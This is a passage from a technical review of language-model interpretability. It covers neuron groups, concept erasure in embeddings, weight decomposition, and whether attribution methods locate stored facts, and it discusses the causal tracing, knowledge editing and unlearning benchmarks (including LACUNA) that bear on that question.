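$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0.$$

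Each column of $Z$ is a group of neurons with a weight for each member, and $Y$ gives the strength of each group at each token. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation updates $Z$ and $Y$ alternately and keeps only the largest weights in each group. The weights in $Z$ can be negative because coefficients can be. A group with weights $z_i$ writes the direction $\sum_i z_i v_i$, a weighted sum of existing value vectors, so the direction can be traced to specific neurons.

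The method relies on neurons being active together, but shared activity doesn't always reveal a concept. In the "Monday" example, the method could reproduce all three patterns of activity with two groups of one neuron each, and "Monday" would have no group of its own.

In GPT-2 Large, Shafran and colleagues found a core set of neurons shared by all seven days of the week, along with neurons specific to each day. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Wednesday's own neurons raised the "Wednesday" logit by 2.5 and lowered the other days' logits by 2.7 to 4.3. Attributing the difference between the "Wednesday" and "Thursday" logits would therefore identify Wednesday's own neurons but miss the core, whose effects on the two logits nearly cancel. The researchers suggest that when an SAE splits a broad feature into narrow ones, the split may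 reflect real structure of this kind.

They also tested 100 groups per layer by amplifying each one while Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma-2-2B continued the words "I think that". A language model judged how well the text expressed the group's concept and how fluent it was. The groups steered the text better than features from public SAEs in every layer tested. The experiments used fewer than 500 groups per layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

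### Erasing a concept from the embeddings too

Suslik and Geva, who both worked on PISCES, later combined neuron groups with edits outside the feed-forward layers. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), they factorise each layer's coefficients on 300 sentences about a concept and 300 neutral ones. They keep the groups that are at least twice as strong on words found only in the concept's sentences, provided a language model agrees that the group matches the concept. They then remove the direction $\hat{f}$, scaled to length 1, that each group writes:

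$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \delta\,(v_i \cdot \hat{f})\,\hat{f}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, the edited vector has no component along $\hat{f}$. The formula applies to every value vector in the layer, not just those of the neurons in the group used to find the direction. The method treats the key side of the layer similarly.

Their addition, EMBER, factorises the input embeddings, the vectors the model first uses to represent each token. It subtracts the concept's share from the embeddings of at most 86 related tokens in Gemma and 174 in Llama. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions for 18 concepts, where guessing gives 25%.

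| Edit | Gemma: concept | Gemma: similar topics | Llama: concept | Llama: similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| Feed-forward layers | 43.7% | 69.9% | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| Embeddings (EMBER) | 49.4% | 86.4% | 45.8% | 85.4% |
| Both | 37.7% | 77.8% | 29.1% | 76.4% |
| Random noise in the same embeddings | 62.2% | 87.6% | 76.9% | 90.6% |

Changing a few dozen embeddings erased almost as much of the concept as editing the feed-forward layers did, with less damage to similar topics. After relearning, Llama scored 35% on questions about the concept with both edits, compared with 70% with RMU alone. Even a complete list of the relevant value vectors would therefore leave out part of what the model uses for the concept.

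The edits could be quite specific. After an edit to remove Harry Potter, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry. But after an edit to remove Valentine's Day, Llama fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions. PISCES seems to impair a model's ability to produce an answer more than its ability to recognise one.

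### Decomposing the weight matrices

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, break up the weights directly. Their method, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W \approx \sum_c w_c\, r_c^\top.$$

Each component has a read direction $r_c$ and a write direction $w_c$. The matrix that holds a layer's value vectors takes the list of coefficients $m$ as input, and each component adds $(r_c \cdot m)\,w_c$ to the output. A value vector is the special case where $r_c$ picks out one neuron. The read direction of a learned component can combine several neurons instead, and there can be more components than neurons.

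Many such sums would reproduce the same matrix, so the training objective favours components that add up to the original weights with as few as possible needed at each token. A second network predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each component at each token. Training multiplies each component by a number between $g$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. It draws some of these numbers at random and searches for others that change the output most. A further penalty discourages components that are important too often, since these may combine several unrelated functions.

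A component thus counts as unimportant only if one can remove it in any combination with other unimportant components. In the "Monday" example, $v_1$ and $v_2$ cancel each other's effects on "guitar" and "invoice". If two components did nothing except cancel each other, removing both would not change the output but removing only one would, so both would count as important under the objective.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. The number used hardly changed when they made between half and four times as many components available, whereas larger transcoders used more features. This is good evidence that the method avoids splitting, at least in a model this small.

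The reconstruction was less accurate. With only the important components, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. Removing only components that the method had labelled unimportant could still wreck the output if they were chosen by a longer search for harmful combinations.

An experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues shows why a small circuit that reproduces a prediction may not fully explain it. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping just six components raised this to 0.895, but restoring other components in the most harmful combination lowered it to below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand such tests had 150 components, and the probability could still fall to 0.443. Many of the extra components seem to be needed to suppress other predictions, a role that testing the six alone can't detect.

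The researchers also changed the write direction of one component so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this better and with fewer side effects, even though they had picked a favourable case for their edit. The computation required is a further obstacle. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce it by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large component. For a four-layer model's handling of CSS, the language for styling web pages, this took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. They also removed memorised passages from a 12-layer model with negligible side effects.

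### Recognising a spread-out concept from its scores

Someone with only a list of value-vector scores can look first at how quickly they fall. Sort the positive scores $s_i$ from largest to smallest and check what share of their total the top vectors hold. A useful summary is the effective number of vectors:

$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

If 100 vectors score 0.1 each, $N$ is 100. If one scores 5 and fifty score 0.1 each, the total is the same but $N$ is about 4. Negative scores need a separate calculation because they would otherwise cancel positive ones. In Yu and Ananiadou's language questions for Llama-7B, the top 100 neurons accounted for only about 8% of the total positive score.

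A slow decline can also come from thousands of small estimation errors. One way to check is to remove a group of lower-ranked vectors, such as those ranked 101 to 1,000, and compare the effect with that of removing equally active random vectors from the same layers. If removing the ranked vectors has a larger effect, the long tail reflects real contributions to the behaviour.

The other sign is that changing several value vectors together has an effect different from the sum of their separate effects. If many small effects do add up, single-vector scores still describe the concept well, even though it is spread out. Otherwise, one should look for groups of vectors that interact before editing any of them.

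Whether the losses from removing separate components add up depends on the target score. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, two components help to close an angle bracket. Removing one lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses in probability (0.50 against 0.69) but larger in log-probability (2.48 against 2.05). In log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the two are almost equal (3.22 against 3.19), so the components act nearly independently. For $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the "Monday" example, the joint loss is smaller than the sum even in log-odds (2.0 against 6.6).

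## Whether attribution finds where knowledge is stored

An attribution score measures how an answer depends on a value vector. Many studies of factual recall also treat the highest-scoring vectors as the place where the model stores the fact. That inference needs separate support, and most experiments testing it have produced evidence against it or been inconclusive.

### The storage claim

The storage claim is that a fact is stored in the parameters of a few feed-forward neurons, and that attribution can find those neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this the knowledge neuron thesis in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* "A few" usually means two to five, the range Dai and colleagues aimed for when they set their thresholds.

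There is good evidence for the weaker claim that changing these neurons changes the probability of the answer, but this doesn't establish that they store the knowledge. A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" as the capital of Ireland might link Ireland and Dublin in its parameters, or it might pass on an answer that earlier layers computed.

If attribution finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Removing the neurons it identifies should usually remove the answer, and rewording the question should not change which neurons matter.

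### Causal tracing and editing

The best-known test of the prediction about edits uses causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced together with ROME. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record what every layer adds at every token. In this example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
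3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token put back the recorded outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If step 3 raised the probability to 0.40, the effect would be 0.43. Unlike ablation, tracing tests whether a component's normal output is enough to recover the answer. It also treats each feed-forward layer as a whole, so it can't single out a value vector.

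Averaged over many facts, the tracing effect is largest in early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore chose to edit there, and ROME's default for GPT-J is layer 6. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. The study used ROME to edit 652 facts that GPT-J knew, each at nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the fact's tracing effect at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

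Those percentages are less decisive than they look because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the layer's influence must come from the failures at the last one. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the situation that tracing creates.

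Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit is not evidence that the edited layer already stored the fact. The FiNE experiment also suggests this, since editing random neurons changed LLaMA-2's answer almost as reliably as editing the selected ones.

This result doesn't refute causal tracing as a description of the model. Hase and colleagues still think it shows where the model's internal vectors carry information about a fact. They regard that as a different question from where to intervene, and it also differs from the question of where the parameters store the fact. A layer's output may help to restore "Seattle" only because it identifies the building, which later layers then use to supply the city.

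Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report results somewhat more favourable to tracing. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Park and Jo compared two of these models with two ordinary models of about the same size, which write from left to right. In all four, tracing pointed to early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, though less sharply in the diffusion models. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at that token, in a range of layers that overlapped with the traced range but did not match it exactly. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by measuring directly how well edits worked.

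The two studies are compatible, because averages over many facts can point to roughly the right region even if differences between individual facts are uninformative. The overlap is also easy to achieve, since edits succeeded over a broad range of layers. Even at the right location, edits failed much more often in the diffusion models than in the ordinary ones when the new answer was several tokens long. Park and Jo fixed most of this by changing how they optimised the edit, and kept its location the same.

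### Two neurons for grammatical number

Niu and colleagues tested whether removing the neurons removes the answer. They used grammar because a grammatical choice has one clear alternative, whereas a question about Canada's capital has many possible wrong answers. In "Carl cures those horses", for example, the alternative to "those" is "that". They applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to BERT, using 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those".

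The procedure found two neurons. One appeared for all the combinations with "these" or "those", and the other for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Neither appeared for determiners of the other grammatical number. The procedure uses a threshold to keep the number of neurons small, but it doesn't force the same neurons to appear for different nouns. Setting the plural neuron's coefficient to zero also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search hadn't used any of these words.

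By Dai and colleagues' standards, this is an excellent localisation, but suppressing the neurons rarely changed which word the model gave the higher probability. On the test where suppression had the largest effect, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues also cite earlier results for facts, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

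The rest of the model still gets the answer right without the two neurons, which undermines the claim that they hold the rule. The result fits better with two neurons that make unusually large contributions to a decision shared with many others. Overturning a prediction is a harsh standard for judging the size of their effect, however. An intervention that reduces a model's preference for "those" over "that" from 99:1 to 60:40 removes most of the preference without changing the prediction.

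Niu and colleagues also argue that feed-forward neurons hold patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns don't deserve the name "knowledge". Their evidence is that suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. This word has no grammatical number, since "scattered rioting" is grammatical, but it usually comes before plural nouns.

They support this with edits made by ROME. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". These failures show that the edits were shallow. They are weaker evidence about the original facts, because an edit can be shallow even if the knowledge it overrides is not. A model might also store the two directions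 of a fact separately, so that changing one leaves the other intact. Part of the disagreement is over how much a pattern must generalise before it counts as knowledge.

### Different wordings, different neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether rewording a question changes which neurons are identified for a fact. They identified the neurons separately for each wording, then calculated a consistency score by dividing the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the number found for any. If three wordings led to eleven different neurons and only one of these was found more than once, the score would be 1/11, or about 0.09. The score is lenient, since a neuron doesn't have to be found for every wording to count.

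In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of the facts were inconsistent under all three attribution methods, with an average score of about 0.03. The figure was 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold for consistency, but changing it would not support the storage claim much. Even the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3 averaged less than 0.2, meaning that more than four fifths of their neurons were identified for only one wording.

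Low consistency could be a fault of the attribution methods. In the experiments on repetition loops, neuron rankings differed greatly between two recordings of a loop on the same prompt, and such noise would hide a fixed set of neurons if one existed. Chen and colleagues therefore also zeroed the parameters of the neurons they had found for one wording and measured how often this erased the answer.

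| Facts in LLaMA3-8B | Same wording | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 28% | 30% |
| Inconsistent | 34% | 4% |

The neurons for an inconsistent fact thus affected almost only the wording that Chen and colleagues had used to find them. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the success rate on other wordings to 40%, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity and damaged its answers to unrelated questions.

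Chen and colleagues propose replacing the storage claim with query localization, the view that neurons are associated with a question rather than a fact, and that the attention layers select which neurons are used to answer it. An editing method that accounts for consistency did 8–9% better than two others at erasing facts from LLaMA3-8B.

The replacement fits their results but drops most of what made the storage claim interesting. If every wording can have its own neurons, a list of neurons describes how the model answers one prompt, which is close to the weaker claim about effects. The results also don't rule out a single store. A model could keep a fact in one place in its early layers and use different later neurons to turn it into an answer for each wording. Attribution with a score that favours neurons near the output would then find the later neurons and miss the store.

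### Checking one method against another

Comparing attribution methods can help detect errors in the calculation, but it cannot settle where knowledge is stored. Park and Jo compared their traced location with the results of activation × gradient, which pointed to the same token and layers. Both methods measure influence on the probability of the answer, so they could agree perfectly and both be wrong about storage.

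*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as circularity. If one attribution method defines where a fact is stored, a second method's score measures only how well it agrees with the first.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supplements attribution with an intervention. It presents a benchmark of hundreds of "concept vectors", parameter vectors that each encode a concrete concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, whereas directly ablating them removed the associated knowledge. The ablation is good evidence that the vectors matter, but it can't show that the model stores the concept only there. The parameters that other unlearning methods change may also store the concept.

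Researchers can choose where a model stores new information by allowing only certain parameters to change during training. They can then test whether attribution finds those parameters.

### Injected sentences

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested whether attribution methods could find whole value vectors that had been trained to store a sentence. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had not seen these sentences in training. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked a small share of its value vectors at random, and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence.

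The table shows the share of changed value vectors that each method found when Chang and colleagues had changed 0.1% of the vectors and the method could select 0.1%.

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, pushed towards 0 or 1 | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Learned mask with a penalty on its size | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| Zero ablation, one neuron at a time | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% | Not run |
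| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| Coefficient size × length of the value vector | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every method did far better than chance, so attribution can find information in value vectors to some extent. This is the best evidence for the second half of the storage claim. The learned masks did best, and Chang and colleagues think this is because the method evaluates many neurons together.

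The row for zero ablation is the most instructive, because ablation measures a neuron's effect exactly. Yet in GPT-2 XL, about 86% of the neurons it selected had value vectors that the training never changed. Those neurons did affect the sentence, perhaps because they supply grammar or common words, but they didn't hold the new information. A neuron can therefore have a large effect on an answer without storing the information behind it, so even a perfect estimate of its effect can be a poor guide to where that information is stored.

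The benchmark also has weaknesses. Some of the vectors that Chang and colleagues trained may contribute nothing, and no method should find those. The training may also leave traces that have little to do with the sentence. In the Pythia models, coefficient size × length did better than integrated gradients, although it doesn't take into account what a vector writes. This is probably because the training made the chosen vectors longer.

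Chang and colleagues also tested text that models had memorised during their original training, where nobody knows which neurons the methods should find. In GPT-2 XL, they removed about 300 neurons, 0.1% of each layer except the lowest. Removing the neurons chosen by the best method lowered the model's accuracy on the memorised text by 34.6 percentage points. Most of the text survived, even though 300 neurons is many more than the storage claim allows. Removing the same number from a single layer did less damage, except in one low layer, where it harmed all memorised text. The chosen neurons also weren't specific to one text, since removing those for one postal address damaged other addresses too. This could be an error of the method, or the model may really use the same neurons for related texts.

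### Does the right location help?

Finding the right vectors would matter in practice if it made facts easier to remove. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this with 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They trained a model on 90% of this data, then on the remaining 10% while changing only a random tenth of the model's value vectors. They then tried to make the model forget that 10% by changing either the same vectors or a different random tenth.

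Knowing the right vectors gave no clear advantage in unlearning. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retaining, no difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Lee and colleagues also trained vectors directly to reproduce the feed-forward outputs of a model that had never learned the material, and they came about as close with the wrong vectors as with the right ones.

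A tenth of the value vectors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama is nearly 46,000 vectors, so it isn't surprising that they can compensate for changes elsewhere. This compensation may also leave the original information in place. The measures assess the model's outputs, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether the forgotten answers come back after further training.

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues chose vectors with existing attribution methods. One of these, WAGLE, scores each parameter by weight × gradient, with a correction for harm to the facts one wants to keep. They averaged these signed scores over each value vector, which, apart from the correction, gives the same ranking as the signed sum. On their main measure of the balance, WAGLE scored 0.525 in Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.529 for random vectors, and 0.517 in OLMo2-7B, against 0.582. In the controlled experiment, even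 the right vectors were no better than random ones, so these results don't show that signed sums choose the wrong vectors.

### LACUNA

LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, places information in individual parameters on a larger scale. They continued training two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with 1,200 synthetic personal profiles containing details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the profiles into six groups. Ordinary text could change every parameter, but each group of profiles could change only its own 5% of the maskable parameters, which exclude the input embeddings, the normalisation weights and the last two layers. The six sets of parameters don't overlap. With sets of 1% or 2%, the models failed to memorise enough of the profiles.

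Three groups are for forgetting and three for keeping. After running an unlearning method, Boglioni and colleagues measure how much and in which direction each parameter changed. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen parameter from the groups to be forgotten has a higher change score than a randomly chosen parameter from outside them. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and report the most favourable one for each method.

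They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits layers that earlier work had selected with causal tracing. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change, and SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. For comparison, they added OracleGrad, a simple gradient method that is given the right parameters and changes only those. The table gives results for email addresses in the smaller model.

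| Method | Precision | Tokens of the forgotten details still correct | Tokens of the kept details still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

Precision was almost the same for other details and in the larger model: 0.500 for AlphaEdit, at most 0.501 for MemFlex, 0.512 to 0.516 for SimNPO, and 0.910 to 0.915 for OracleGrad. OracleGrad's precision is high by design. More interestingly, it made the model forget more than the other methods did, and the model kept everything it should have.

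OracleGrad's advantage partly held in a stress test, in which Boglioni and colleagues trained the models further on other profiles and then asked 200 times for each forgotten detail. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant to leaking phone and licence numbers, despite its near-chance precision.

These results may not contradict those of Lee and colleagues, who found no benefit from knowing the location, because the two comparisons differ. Lee and colleagues ran the same unlearning method on the right vectors and on the wrong ones. Boglioni and colleagues compare OracleGrad with methods that have different objectives, and they don't run it on an equally large set of wrong parameters, so some of OracleGrad's success may come from the method rather than the location. Unlike ordinary training, their design also keeps the profiles to be forgotten in different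 parameters from the profiles to be kept, which makes it easy to remove one set without harming the other.

### Why LACUNA can't judge whole vectors

LACUNA measures which parameters an unlearning method changed. None of the methods it tested ranks value vectors, so it doesn't test the vector scores discussed in earlier sections. Even a method that did rank them would be hard to test on LACUNA, because Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's parameters at random. A value vector with 4,096 parameters contains about 205 from each of the six groups, and rarely fewer than 160 or more than 250, so no vector belongs to any one group.

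Even a perfect ranking of value vectors would score close to chance on LACUNA. The three groups to be forgotten take up 15% of the parameters, or about 614 in each value vector, with a standard deviation of 23. If the vectors were ranked by exactly how many of these parameters they contain, and each parameter were given its vector's score, the precision would be only about 0.512, about the same as SimNPO's. LACUNA therefore can't show whether a vector-level method works.

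### A test for whole value vectors

A version of LACUNA for value vectors would give each group of profiles its own set of complete vectors. This seems feasible, because in preliminary experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, models memorised the profiles about as well with sets of complete neurons and attention heads as with scattered parameters. Chang and colleagues have injected single sentences into complete vectors, but they used a separate copy of the model for each sentence, and the model had to reproduce it word for word. A test of factual storage would need many facts in one model and several wordings of every question.

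For each group, one would then score all the value vectors by signed sum, absolute sum, ablation and a learned mask, and check how highly each score ranks that group's vectors. The other groups' vectors make a good control because they were trained in the same way. If a score ranks all six groups' vectors highly on every question, it only separates changed vectors from unchanged ones.

Deleting a vector removes what it learned from ordinary text along with the new facts, which is probably one reason zero ablation did poorly on Chang and colleagues' benchmark. Because the earlier version of the model is available, one can instead restore each vector's old value and measure how much of the answer disappears. This is a fairer measure of what the vector contributes to the new facts. It can't serve as a method for finding the vectors that store those facts, since anyone with both versions of the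 model could compare them to see which vectors had changed.

One could test whether location matters for removing facts by running the same unlearning method on three sets of vectors: the vectors that store the facts, those that an attribution score selects, and an equal number of active vectors from the same layers. One would then try to restore the facts with further training.

Even a perfect result would show only that attribution can find a fact in the vectors where researchers put it. Facts learned in ordinary training may not be confined to a few value vectors, because that training changes parameters throughout the model on every example and doesn't require a fact to stay in one place.
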